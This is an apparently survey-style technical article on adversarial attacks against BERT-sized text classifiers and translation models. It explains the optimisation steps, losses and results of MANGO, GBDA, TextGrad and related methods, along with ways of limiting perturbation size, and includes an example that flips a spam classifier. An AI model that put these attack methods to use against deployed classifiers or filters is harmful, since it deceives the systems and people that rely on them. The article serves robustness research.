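To choose the token for a position, MANGO scores each token. Half of the score is the token's current probability, since a probable token needs a smaller change. The other half measures whether the change points in the direction that lowers the loss, according to the gradient. MANGO then runs a forward pass for each of the top candidates, up to five, and keeps the one with the lowest true loss. Combining a gradient shortlist with an exact check also improves on plain HotFlip, but in MANGO the rest of the text can still change in response to the choice. In a test on ten film reviews, starting with the position whose probabilities were most spread out gave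 a lower final loss than starting with the least spread out, and using both halves of the score was better than using one.

Gaiński and Bałazy compared MANGO with a "naive" version that uses the same loss but converts every token at once after optimisation. They also tested GBDA, a 2021 attack that optimises similar probabilities and then samples whole texts from them until one works. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. BERT's accuracy before the attacks is high because the texts came from its training data.

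| Task | No attack | Naive | GBDA | MANGO | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 99.6% | 43.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 20.1% |
| IMDB reviews | 98.2% | 30.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 99.9% | 35.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 1.9% |
| MNLI, changing the premise | 94.7% | 31.6% | 5.9% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| MNLI, changing the hypothesis | 94.7% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

The difference between the naive version and MANGO is the best measurement here of how much attack success is lost to discretisation. On AG's News, the naive attack failed on over 40% of texts and MANGO on under 3%. Some of this difference may come from MANGO's extra optimisation steps and its tests of several candidates, rather than from the one-at-a-time order. The difference was smallest for MNLI hypotheses, which are short, as expected if rounding errors add up over a text. But it was not largest for the long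 IMDB reviews, so length can't be the whole explanation.

Averaged over nine film reviews, the naive version reached the lowest loss of the three methods during optimisation, but its loss rose sharply when it discretised the tokens. GBDA's loss was higher during optimisation but rose much less at the end. MANGO's loss jumped each time it fixed a token, then fell as the other positions adjusted, and it finished lowest. A very low loss before discretisation therefore doesn't indicate that an attack will succeed.

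The advantage over greedy search is less clear. MANGO reduced BERT's accuracy more than BERT-ATTACK did on four of the five tasks, but it did much worse on Yelp, and BERT-ATTACK kept its IMDB reviews closer to the originals (a similarity of 0.96, against 0.88 for MANGO). Gaiński and Bałazy point out that greedy attacks stop as soon as the label changes, while MANGO keeps optimising until the model gives a wrong label with high confidence, which reduces similarity somewhat. The MANGO and T-PGD results both come from BERT-sized classifiers and may not hold for current large models.

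They also built a version for attackers who can't access gradients. It adds random noise to the probabilities' parameters, records how the loss changes and estimates the gradient from many trials. The victim model still has to accept mixtures of tokens as input, which an ordinary text interface doesn't allow. On AG's News, this version reduced BERT's accuracy to 9.7%, but the average similarity to the original texts dropped from 0.78 to 0.57.

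A high similarity score doesn't guarantee a valid attack. Gaiński and Bałazy show four texts, chosen at random from those on which MANGO, GBDA and a greedy attack all succeeded with a similarity above 0.9. In one, the premise describes houses full of embroidery and lace, and the hypothesis is "there is no embroidery in the houses", a contradiction. MANGO changed the hypothesis to "there is no erosion in the ruins", and BERT classified the new pair as "neutral" with 99% confidence. The premise mentions neither erosion nor ruins, so the new label is correct.

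## How can an attack optimise over mixtures of candidate words?

MANGO, the attack that fixes its tokens one at a time, feeds the model weighted averages of token embeddings. This is a relaxation, the general name for replacing a choice among separate words with a continuous variable that has gradients. If π_j is the probability of token j at a given position, e(j) is its embedding and V is the number of tokens, the model receives

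ẽ = π_1·e(1) + π_2·e(2) + … + π_V·e(V).

When one probability is 1, ẽ is the embedding of an ordinary token; otherwise it is a mixture of token embeddings. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each probability, so the attacker can shift weight towards tokens that help the attack.

Probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a mixture always lies between the embeddings of real tokens. Projected gradient descent on embeddings doesn't have this restriction. However, the restriction is loose if every token in the vocabulary is a candidate. BERT has 30,522 tokens and only 768 numbers per embedding, so mixtures can vary in practically every direction. With 50 candidates, they can vary in at most 49 directions.

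### A mixture can work when no word does

Suppose that embeddings are single numbers. One candidate word is at 0 and the other is at 2, and the model makes a mistake only when the number is between 0.5 and 1.2. Neither word fools it. But a mixture of 60% of the first word and 40% of the second is at

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8,

where the model is wrong. An optimiser that sees only the mixture has found a perfect attack, and no text corresponds to it.

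The optimiser has calculated the loss for an average of the two words' embeddings, but the attacker needs the average of the losses for the words themselves. If a mistake by the model scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1, the loss for the averaged embedding is 0. The model answers correctly with either actual word, however, so drawing one at random with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 gives an average loss of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. Changing the probabilities cannot lower it.

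The same thing happens with optimised embeddings in real models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the embeddings in their attack on reasoning models with the nearest real tokens, the loss typically returned to its level before optimisation.

### Sampling with Gumbel noise

One remedy is to draw words at random during the search as well as at the end. A random draw has no gradient, so the Gumbel-softmax method instead draws mixtures that are close to single words.

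Give each token j a score θ_j. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(θ_j). Now add random noise g_j to each score, where g = −log(−log u) and u is a random number between 0 and 1. This is Gumbel noise, and it has a convenient property: the token with the highest noisy score is token j exactly as often as j's probability requires. Picking the highest score is still an abrupt choice, so the method applies a softmax to the noisy scores instead:

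weight of token j = exp((θ_j + g_j)/T) / Σ_v exp((θ_v + g_v)/T).

The temperature T controls how evenly the weight spreads. As T approaches zero, nearly all of it goes to one token.

In the two-word example, scores of 0 and −0.405 give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the noise is 0.2 for the first word and 0.9 for the second, then at T = 1 the second word gets 57% of the weight and the mixture is at 1.15, where the model is wrong. At T = 0.1 the second word gets 95% and the mixture is at 1.90, where the model is right. Over many draws, the share of mixtures that land in the misleading range is as follows:

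| Temperature | Mixtures between 0.5 and 1.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 4% |

At a low temperature, the optimiser's samples therefore show that the attack does not work, but at a temperature of 1 more than a third of them still appear to succeed.

A low temperature also makes the mixture harder to optimise, because weights near 0 or 1 hardly respond to small changes in the scores. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, met a form of this problem with FinBERT, a classifier for financial text. They gave each original token a score of 20 and every other token a score of 0, which put 99.994% of the weight on the original. The softmax was so flat there that they lowered the original token's score to 10 for one experiment. This left the original with only about 42% of the weight, so a mixture that is easier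 to optimise can be far from any actual text.

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already used Gumbel noise to attack text classifiers. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network to choose which words to change, then a second to choose replacements from the 500 most frequent words. Once trained, the networks could alter a new text without further search. The method was fast, but Yang and colleagues rated its success as only "medium", below that of their greedy search.

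### GBDA

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known attack of this kind, the gradient-based distributional attack (GBDA). This white-box attack optimises the probabilities separately for each text. It stores its scores in a matrix Θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary.

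1. Set every score to 0, except that the original token at each position gets 12 or 15.
2. Draw ten versions of the text with Gumbel-softmax. Each version is a sequence of mixtures.
3. Run the versions through the victim model and through a language model, and compute the loss.
4. Update Θ with the gradient, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 100 updates.
5. Draw real texts from the final probabilities, one token per position. Stop at the first one that the victim model gets wrong, or after 100 texts.

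With BERT's vocabulary, a starting score of 12 gives the original token 84% of the probability and a score of 15 gives it 99%. The search therefore begins close to the original text, but with some probability on every other token.

The loss in step 3 has three parts. The first is a margin loss, which compares the scores that the victim model gives the labels before it turns them into probabilities:

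margin loss = max(score of correct label − highest score of a wrong label + κ, 0).

If the correct label scores 4, the best wrong label scores 1 and κ is 5, the loss is 8. It reaches zero only when a wrong label leads by at least 5. Guo and colleagues tried values of 3, 5 and 10 for κ. Requiring a clear lead probably helps in step 5, because the loss can rise somewhat when real tokens replace the mixtures.

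The second part is a fluency penalty. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the penalty is larger when the model assigns the actual tokens low probability. For a mixture, the attack averages this penalty over the tokens according to their weights. Guo and colleagues give an example using a news item about Turkey and the European Union. Without the penalty, the attack produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". With it, the attack produced "the eurozone Union" and changed "talks with Turkey" to "talks with Barcelona", which is readable but alters the facts.

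The third part penalises loss of meaning. It uses BERTScore, which compares vectors that the language model computes from the whole context to match each token of the original with the most similar token in the altered text. Rare words count for more. The penalty is 1 minus the score, multiplied by a weight between 20 and 200. A higher weight keeps the text closer to the original but makes the attack less likely to succeed.

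Drawing up to 100 texts in step 5 matters because each draw picks words for many positions. Suppose an attack works only if five positions all get the right word, and each does so with probability 0.6. A single draw gets all five right only 8% of the time, but at least one of 100 draws almost certainly will. As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out, a text that fools the model proves that the model is vulnerable, while a failed search shows only that the texts it tried did not work.

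### GBDA's results

Guo and colleagues attacked three models on 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 94.8% → 6.6% | 94.4% → 5.4% | 95.1% → 2.5% |
| DBPedia (article topics) | 99.2% → 5.2% | 99.1% → 7.6% | 99.2% → 7.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8% → 2.9% | 96.3% → 3.4% | 97.3% → 4.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 93.8% → 7.6% | 87.6% → 0.1% | 93.0% → 3.0% |

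The average similarity to the original texts ranged from 0.80 to 0.98. All three models date from 2018 or 2019 and are tiny by current standards.

Some of GBDA's successes are questionable. One published example, labelled "contradiction", pairs a rule that pesticide levels should stay below certain official values "where available" with the statement that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the victim model classified the new statement as implied by the rule. Many readers would agree with that classification, in which case the model was right.

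Other researchers have measured lower success rates for GBDA. In the original test on AG's News, it cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, which means it succeeded on 97% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly. The equivalent figure was 87% in Gaiński and Bałazy's comparison with MANGO and 70% in Hou and colleagues' test. The three tests used different copies of BERT and different texts, but the weight of the similarity penalty probably explains part of the gap. Hou and colleagues set it to 200 on this dataset, the top of the original range, because lower values produced very poor texts. A success rate for GBDA is hard to interpret without knowing that weight.

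### TextGrad

GBDA has no separate variable for whether to change a word. A word stays the same if its original token keeps most of the probability, and only the penalties limit the number of changes. TextGrad, which Hou and colleagues proposed as an alternative to HotFlip, has separate variables for whether to change a word and which replacement to use, and optimises them together.

TextGrad starts with up to 50 candidates for each position, which a masked language model generates in one pass over the original text. It removes antonyms, function words and pieces of words. The site variable z_i is 1 if the attack changes position i and 0 otherwise. The replacement variable u_ij is 1 if candidate j is used there and 0 otherwise. The relaxation allows both variables to take any value from 0 to 1. The site variables must sum to at most k, the number of changes allowed, and the replacement variables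 at each position must sum to 1.

1. Treat the values as probabilities and draw 20 real texts. A position with z = 0.3 changes in about six of them.
2. Run each text forward and backward through the victim model, and average the 20 gradients for z and for u.
3. Move z and u a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Project them back onto the allowed values. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there have been 20 updates.
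5. Draw 20 more texts. Of those that fool the victim model, keep the one with the lowest perplexity. If none does, start again from new random values, up to ten times.

To see how the projection in step 4 works, suppose that a text has four words, the attack may change one, and the update has produced z = (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, −0.1). The projection first sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The total is now 1.8, which is over the limit of 1, so the projection goes back to the original values, subtracts the same amount from each, and clips again, choosing the amount that makes the total exactly 1. Here the amount is 0.3, and the result is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The replacement variables are projected the same way, except that their total must always equal 1, so the projection sometimes has to add to the values instead of subtracting.

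The projection gives the nearest allowed point, which is unique because the allowed values form a convex set (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it). Unlike GBDA's softmax, the projection can also set a probability to exactly zero, which rules out that change for the moment.

TextGrad's loss is a margin loss with κ = 0 plus a fluency penalty for each change. Once a sampled text fools the victim model, its margin loss is zero and only the fluency penalty still affects the gradient. GBDA continues to optimise for misclassification until a wrong label scores clearly higher than the correct one.

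TextGrad gives the victim model only real texts, never mixtures. In the two-word example, each of the 20 texts would contain the word at 0 or the word at 2, so the margin loss would stay above zero and the mixture would not be counted as a success. The gradients might still be misleading. The loss may fall both as the embedding moves right from 0 and as it moves left from 2, so the gradient at each word would make the other word look better than it is.

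HotFlip has the same weakness. For a single sampled text, the gradient for z_i is the first-order estimate of the effect of swapping the word at position i. TextGrad improves on HotFlip by averaging that estimate over 20 texts in which other words change too, and by adjusting probabilities gradually instead of making one swap outright.

### TextGrad against greedy search

Hou and colleagues gave a greedy search the same candidate words as TextGrad, so differences in success rate come mostly from the search method. The table shows attack success rates against BERT. TextGrad gets no restarts in the last two columns, and in the last column it also computes its gradients without random sampling.

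| Dataset | Greedy search | GBDA | TextGrad | No restarts | No restarts or sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.8% | 85.7% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| MNLI | 88.2% | 93.4% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 85.4% |
| RTE | 60.7% | 68.2% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 59.0% |
| QNLI | 68.0% | 63.5% | 70.5% | 65.3% | 55.1% |
| AG's News | 60.4% | 70.3% | 74.5% | 68.9% | 54.2% |

In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question.

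The full attack beat greedy search on all five datasets. Without restarts, it lost only on QNLI, so its advantage there depends on having several attempts. When Hou and colleagues also removed the random sampling, the success rate dropped by another 6 to 15 percentage points and greedy search did better on every dataset. To beat greedy search, the attack therefore needs gradients from texts that could really exist.

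MANGO's experiments also support this, because GBDA, which uses sampling, did much better on every task than the "naive" version that converted all its mixtures at once.

On SST-2, TextGrad also did better than greedy search on larger models, with 96.5% to greedy search's 91.1% on RoBERTa and 93.5% to 88.5% on ALBERT. Its texts for BERT had a perplexity of 266, compared with 428 for greedy search, but only TextGrad used a fluency penalty and selected the best of 20 texts.

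These rates count any change in the model's prediction, including changes a reader would agree with. In a small test on SST-2, four people labelled 100 of TextGrad's successful texts as positive or negative, and their answers matched the original label only 43.5% of the time on average. The rate of valid attacks is probably far below 93.5%.

### Memory, search space and tokens

For a 200-token text and BERT's vocabulary, GBDA optimises about 6.1 million numbers, even though a typical attack changes only a few tokens. Guo and colleagues call this "highly over-parameterized". TextGrad uses 200 site variables and 10,000 replacement variables, about 600 times fewer in total. The difference grows with the vocabulary. With Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens, one copy of GBDA's matrix would have 51 million entries, and the ten samples in each step would take up about 2 GB at four bytes per entry. Current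 hardware can handle that, but the models also need memory.

GBDA also needs a language model that uses the same tokens as the victim model, because both must receive the same mixtures. To attack BERT, Guo and colleagues had to train one. Hou and colleagues could not test GBDA on RoBERTa or ALBERT because the published code had no matching language model for them. TextGrad also uses a language model that shares the victim's tokens, but BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT each come with a suitable language model.

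GBDA's larger search can find replacements that no candidate list would contain, while TextGrad is limited to its 50 candidates even when another word would work well. But the short list excludes many replacements that would change the meaning or make no sense, and GBDA has to use penalties to discourage these.

An attack that chooses from the whole vocabulary can also build words from pieces that the victim model would split differently. The attack produces tokens, but most systems accept only text and split it into tokens themselves. For example, GBDA might spell "juicy" with the pieces "jui" and "cy". If the victim model's tokeniser then splits the word into "juic" and "y", the model receives embeddings that the attack never tested. Guo and colleagues found that such errors affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made an attack fail. Their reported accuracies already include the effect.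 TextGrad largely avoids the problem by removing word pieces from its candidates.

Neither attack can insert or delete words, because each variable belongs to a fixed position in the text.

### Translation models

In *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023) adapted GBDA to translation. They kept the Gumbel-softmax sampling and the similarity penalty but replaced the margin loss with the translation model's training loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to a correct reference translation. The attack tries to raise this loss. After 100 updates, it samples 100 texts and keeps the one that damages the translation most.

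The attack counted as successful if it cut the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference, by more than half. On English sentences translated into French and German, it succeeded 65% to 73% of the time against the translation models Marian and mBART50. A method that swaps important tokens for their nearest neighbours in embedding space succeeded 31% to 39% of the time.

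In one example, the attack changed "working group" to "working Players", and Marian left the group's whole name in English instead of translating it into German. This is a real failure, but BLEU compares the output with a translation of the original sentence, so the score also falls when the attack substitutes a word with a different meaning and the model translates it correctly. Some of the measured drop in BLEU may come from such correct translations.

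Newer work on translation has gone back to single swaps. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) argue that continuous relaxations give little control over individual substitutions. Their method keeps a beam of 50 real texts, uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to propose swaps and computes the true loss for each proposal. It lowered the average score on xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, from 0.93 to 0.82. Asking a language model to paraphrase the texts lowered the score only to 0.88.

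The aim was to create harder test sentences, so they did not have to keep the original meaning. A sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting a report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The result shows that searching over real tokens can work well with current translators, but it is not a direct comparison with GBDA.

### Newer attacks that sample real text

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) tested GBDA on models that outline an object in a picture from a written description. Every altered description had to be a correct paraphrase, meaning that a language model gave it the top score for preserving the meaning and it passed a similarity threshold. An attack succeeded if it made the model's outline at least 10% less accurate. Against LISA, a model with 7 billion parameters, GBDA succeeded on 8.4% of one dataset, while asking another language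 model for a paraphrase succeeded on 25.1%.

GBDA had the advantage of access to gradients, so its low figure probably reflects the strict test and GBDA's limit of replacing tokens one for one. Zinkovich and colleagues' own attack, SPARTA, succeeded on 42.4%. It represents the whole sentence as one vector in a continuous space, samples nearby vectors and decodes each into a new sentence, which can differ in length and structure. The victim model receives only these decoded sentences, and SPARTA then moves towards the vectors whose sentences did the most damage.

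Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, apply the same principle to classifiers that judge how two sentences are related. Like GBDA, their attack learns a probability for every possible replacement token. But it draws a real text, sends it to the victim model and calculates a reward r, which is higher when the correct label loses probability and the meaning stays similar. If A(x*) is the probability that the attacker gave to the sampled text x*, the update follows

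r · ∇ log A(x*),

averaged over a batch of texts. This makes tokens that earned a high reward more likely in future. The method, known as policy gradient, estimates the average result over real texts directly and needs no gradients from the victim model. A misleading mixture like the one at 0.8 cannot arise.

The drawback is that each sample gives only one number, the reward, whereas a backward pass would give a rate of change for every token. RL-ATTACK compensates by training one attacker on a whole dataset instead of starting again for each text. After training, it reduced BERT's accuracy to about 2% with at most 20 queries per text, not counting the queries used in training. However, its replacements are not limited to whole words. In one published example, it replaced the final full stop with the letter "g", so the sentence ended in "peopleg", which any reader would notice.

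Diffusion models, which generate output by gradually removing noise, could also search a continuous space and produce text at the end. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), an early attack on text classifiers used a diffusion model in embedding space, but later work has concentrated on chat models and left classifiers "essentially uncultivated".

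## How is the size of the change limited?

An attack with no limit on its changes would always succeed, since it could replace a favourable review with a hostile one. Every attack needs a perturbation budget, which limits how far the altered text may be from the original. Researchers measure that distance in several ways, and their choice affects how often an attack succeeds and what a success means.

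Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, define an adversarial text by two conditions:

1. The model labels the original text correctly, a human reader would give the altered text the same label, and the model gives it a different one.
2. No word's embedding moves by more than ε. In symbols, ‖t_i − t′_i‖ ≤ ε at every position i, where t_i is the embedding of the original word and t′_i is the embedding of its replacement.

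The first condition requires the meaning to stay the same only as far as the label depends on it, so changing "thriller" to "comedy" in a glowing review satisfies it. People can't judge every text tried during the search, so the attack has to rely on something a computer can check, such as the second condition.

### A ball around each word

The second condition puts a ball of radius ε around each word's embedding. This suits PGD, which can project each embedding back into its own ball.

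A ball limits how far the embedding can move, regardless of what the words mean. In the earlier two-number example, words a and b are 0.32 and 0.45 from the current word. A radius of 0.4 would allow a and forbid b even if a were an antonym of the current word and b a synonym.

A single ε can also leave some words with several possible replacements and others with none, because embeddings are unevenly spaced. In BERT-tiny, the two closest tokens are less than a third as far apart as a typical token and its nearest neighbour.

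Finally, separate balls do not limit the number of changed words. Every word in the text may move by ε at the same time.

### One ball for the whole text

An attacker can instead limit the combined length of all the changes. If δ_i is the change to the embedding at position i, the limit is

√(‖δ_1‖² + ‖δ_2‖² + … + ‖δ_n‖²) ≤ ε.

Wang and colleagues use a single ball for the whole sentence when they perturb embeddings to find the words a model is most sensitive to, even though their definition of an adversarial text has a separate ball for each word. With ε = 1 and a sentence of 20 words, separate balls let every word move by 1, for a combined length of about 4.5. A single ball limits the combined length to 1, so one word can move by 1 if the others stay put, or all 20 can move by about 0.22 each.

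A single ball of radius ε limits the number of swaps. If every replacement is at least a distance d from the original word, at most (ε/d)² words can change, so ε = 2 and d = 1 allow up to four swaps. But four swaps are 40% of a ten-word sentence and only 2% of a 200-word review, so the same radius is much looser for short texts. The limit also doesn't account for meaning, so one antonym uses less of the budget than two synonyms at the same distance.

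### Why antonyms are close together

These limits would work better if distance between ordinary word embeddings always matched difference in meaning, which it doesn't. The embeddings are trained on which words appear near each other, so two words that appear in the same contexts get similar vectors. Antonyms often share contexts. For example, almost any sentence about an expensive restaurant would also make sense about an inexpensive one.

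*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows the effect in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, and introduces a correction called counter-fitting. The table gives the nearest neighbours of three words before and after the correction.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
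| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Counter-fitting starts with trained word vectors and lists of synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance d between two words as 1 minus their cosine similarity, so vectors that point the same way have a distance of 0 and vectors at right angles have a distance of 1. It then adjusts the vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties.

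- Each pair of antonyms costs max(0, 1 − d). A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.7 has a distance of 0.3 and costs 0.7. The cost disappears once the vectors are at right angles.
- Each pair of synonyms costs d, which pulls the two words together.
- Each pair of words that started within 0.2 of each other costs max(0, new distance − old distance). This keeps words near their old neighbours unless the lists give a reason to separate them.

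The third cost also spreads the corrections to words that are not on the lists. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 word pairs whose similarity was badly wrong before counter-fitting in Paragram, a second set of vectors, which already represented similarity better than GloVe. Counter-fitting corrected eight of the pairs, and five of those, including the pair "happiness" and "luck", were not on the lists.

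Counter-fitting left nine pairs unrepaired. "Bride" and "groom" were still too close together, as were "breakfast" and "dinner". The table also shows "BBC" becoming one of the nearest neighbours of "British", though it would rarely work as a replacement. The counter-fitted vectors are still a clear improvement. On a standard test that compares similarity scores with human ratings, the rank correlation for GloVe rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Antonyms from the WordNet dictionary alone raised it to 0.52, and synonyms alone raised it to 0.46.

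A later method, ATTRACT-REPEL, moves a pair of words only when their positions compare badly with those of other words. It also replaces the third loss term with one that pulls each vector towards its original position (*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, 2017). But TextFooler and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm both use counter-fitted vectors to find synonyms.

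The victim model usually has its own embeddings, so two words can be close in the counter-fitted space but far apart in the victim's. Wang and colleagues justify their ε-ball by pointing out that most word-level attacks limit distance in a semantic embedding space. However, their ball is in the space of BERT's embedding layer, which is not counter-fitted, so a distance limit that roughly tracks meaning in a counter-fitted space need not do so there.

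### A fixed set of synonyms

An attacker can list the allowed replacements for each word in advance instead of limiting distances in the victim's embedding space. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) write S(x, i) for the set of words allowed at position i of text x, including the original word. The budget then contains every text formed by taking one word from each set.

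The sets of allowed replacements are based on the rules of Alzantot and colleagues. A replacement must be among the original word's eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding space and within a fixed distance of it. It also must not make the text much less likely under a language model. This last rule excludes many words that don't fit the context.

Alzantot and colleagues applied these rules to the current version of the text after each swap. A word could therefore be replaced by its neighbour, then by that neighbour's neighbour, and drift from the original meaning. One swap could also allow or forbid another, which made the set of reachable texts hard to define. Jia and colleagues fix each word's allowed replacements in advance, so the set is exactly defined.

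The sets are small but allow many combinations. The median film review in the IMDB dataset has 10^31 allowed versions, and the review with the most has 10^271.

A fixed set of synonyms limits how each word can change but not how many words can change at once, so small shifts in meaning can add up. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, "best" becomes "better", "made" becomes "delivered" and "films" becomes "movies". The last swap is harmless, but "better" is weaker praise than "best", and a review with a dozen such changes might no longer sound enthusiastic.

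Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) still use this definition in *S-GBT*, allowing the eight nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5. They describe these as distances between GloVe vectors, though, and if they mean the original GloVe vectors, the sets could include antonyms. They also criticise many defences for assuming, often unrealistically, that the defender knows the attacker's synonym set. The three attacks in their own tests take synonyms from WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet (a database that breaks words into units of meaning), so a model could resist every replacement in one set and still fail on a word from another.

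### The space between the synonyms

An attack that optimises over mixtures needs a continuous version of the synonym set. The natural choice is the convex hull of the allowed words' embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages. These are the mixtures that the attacks in the previous section feed to the model. The hull of nine words has at most eight dimensions, whereas an ε-ball extends in every direction of the embedding space.

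The hull's corners are real words with roughly the right meaning, but the points between them are not words. An attack can therefore succeed inside the hull even when no real text would, as in the earlier example with words at 0 and 2.

The hull includes points that match no word, but this is safe for a defender, because a model that is right at every point in the hull is also right for every allowed word. Jia and colleagues use a larger region that is easier to compute with, a box that runs from the lowest to the highest value of each number in the allowed words' embeddings. Suppose that a word and its only synonym are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The hull is the line between them, but the box is the whole square, including (1, 0), which is not a mixture of the two. A failure at such a point is even weaker evidence than a failure in the hull that the model would fail on real text.

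### A cap on the number of changed words

Many attacks, including TextGrad, limit the number or share of words they may change. Hou and colleagues varied this limit and measured attack success rates against BERT on SST-2.

| Attack | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 32% | 57% | 78% | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Greedy search, same candidates | 18% | 49% | 68% | 81% | 88% | 90% |
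| BERT-ATTACK | 19% | 44% | 72% | 85% | 86% | 92% |
| TextFooler | 15% | 43% | 63% | 75% | 83% | 87% |
| HotFlip | 9% | 27% | 40% | 50% | 56% | 60% |

The cap on the share of words an attack may change can matter more than the choice of attack. HotFlip does about as well with a 25% cap as TextGrad does with 10%, and every other attack in the table does better at 15% than TextGrad does at 10%. A success rate therefore means very little without its cap.

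TextGrad's lead over greedy search is also largest under a tight cap. It is 14 percentage points when 5% of words can be changed and 6 points when 30% can. This makes sense because an attack limited to one or two swaps has less room to recover from a poor choice than an attack allowed five. The ranking of the other attacks changes as the cap rises. BERT-ATTACK is behind greedy search at 10%, ahead at 20%, behind again at 25% and ahead at 30%, so a comparison at a single cap can be misleading.

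*Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that SST-2 sentences average about 17 words, so a cap of 5% allows about one swap in a typical sentence, and 25% allows about four.

Zhao and colleagues tried to change as few words as possible, reasoning that a text with fewer changes should keep more of its meaning. Their attack first finds any set of swaps that fools the victim model. It then restores the least important of the changed words and uses a genetic algorithm to look for new replacements for the rest. It repeats these two steps until the search fails. On IMDB reviews, the attack changed 2.3% of words, compared with 8.7% for TextFooler, or about 5 words instead of 20 in a review of average length.

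Changing fewer words did not always keep the text more similar to the original. On Yelp reviews, the new attack changed 4.3% of words and BERT-ATTACK changed 6.8%, but BERT-ATTACK's texts were slightly more similar to the originals (89.7% against 89.1%).

One swap can also change what a text says, and a cap alone would allow "good" to become "bad". Zhao and colleagues' main example is a review that begins "A good film with a solid pedigree". Their attack changed only one of 17 words, replacing "good" with "harmless". TextFooler changed five words and produced obviously worse English, with phrases like "both in newsweek of". But "a harmless film" is faint praise at best, so the smaller change may have done more to alter the verdict.

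### A floor on similarity

Many attacks limit the change to the text as a whole by using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector. They require the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered texts to stay above a set minimum.

The right minimum similarity depends on the encoder. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) used human judgements to set a minimum of 0.98 for sentence similarity, measured with a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, and 0.9 for the similarity between a single word and its replacement. With another encoder, 0.98 might be much stricter or looser. The MANGO example that turned "embroidery" into "erosion" scored above 0.9 by a different measure.

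Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, treat the budget as a list of limits that a text must satisfy together. For ordinary text they use two:

- ‖v − v′‖ < γ_1, where v and v′ are the averages of the counter-fitted word vectors in the original and the altered text.
- |log P(x′) − log P(x)| < γ_2, where P is the probability that a language model gives to the text.

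The second limit keeps the altered text about as ordinary as the original. In a spam email, the attack changed "your application has been accepted" to "your petition has been recognized", along with several other words. The classifier went from 100% confidence that the email was spam to 89% confidence that it was not. Across all the emails tested, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.1% to 39.8%, while random changes reduced it only to 98.6%.

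A similarity limit can miss large changes to the words of a long text. In the simple case where a text is represented by the average of its word vectors, replacing one word with another at a distance of 1 moves the average by 0.1 in a ten-word text and by 0.005 in a 200-word text. A long review can therefore have many more words replaced, or one word replaced with a very different one, without reaching the limit.

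Averages also ignore word order. Swapping "good" and "bad" in "the acting is good but the plot is bad" reverses both claims but leaves the average vector unchanged. The language model probably won't penalise the swap either, since both versions are ordinary English. Modern encoders account for word order, so they should do better on this sentence, but they have other weaknesses. As *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out, researchers have no commonly accepted way to measure how similar two sentences are in meaning, so a sentence can pass a similarity threshold without keeping the original meaning.

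### Soft penalties

Some attacks set no firm limit and instead make large changes costly. They minimise

attack loss + c × penalty,

where c is a weight that the attacker chooses. GBDA uses a weight between 20 and 200 on its similarity penalty, which is 1 minus the similarity score.

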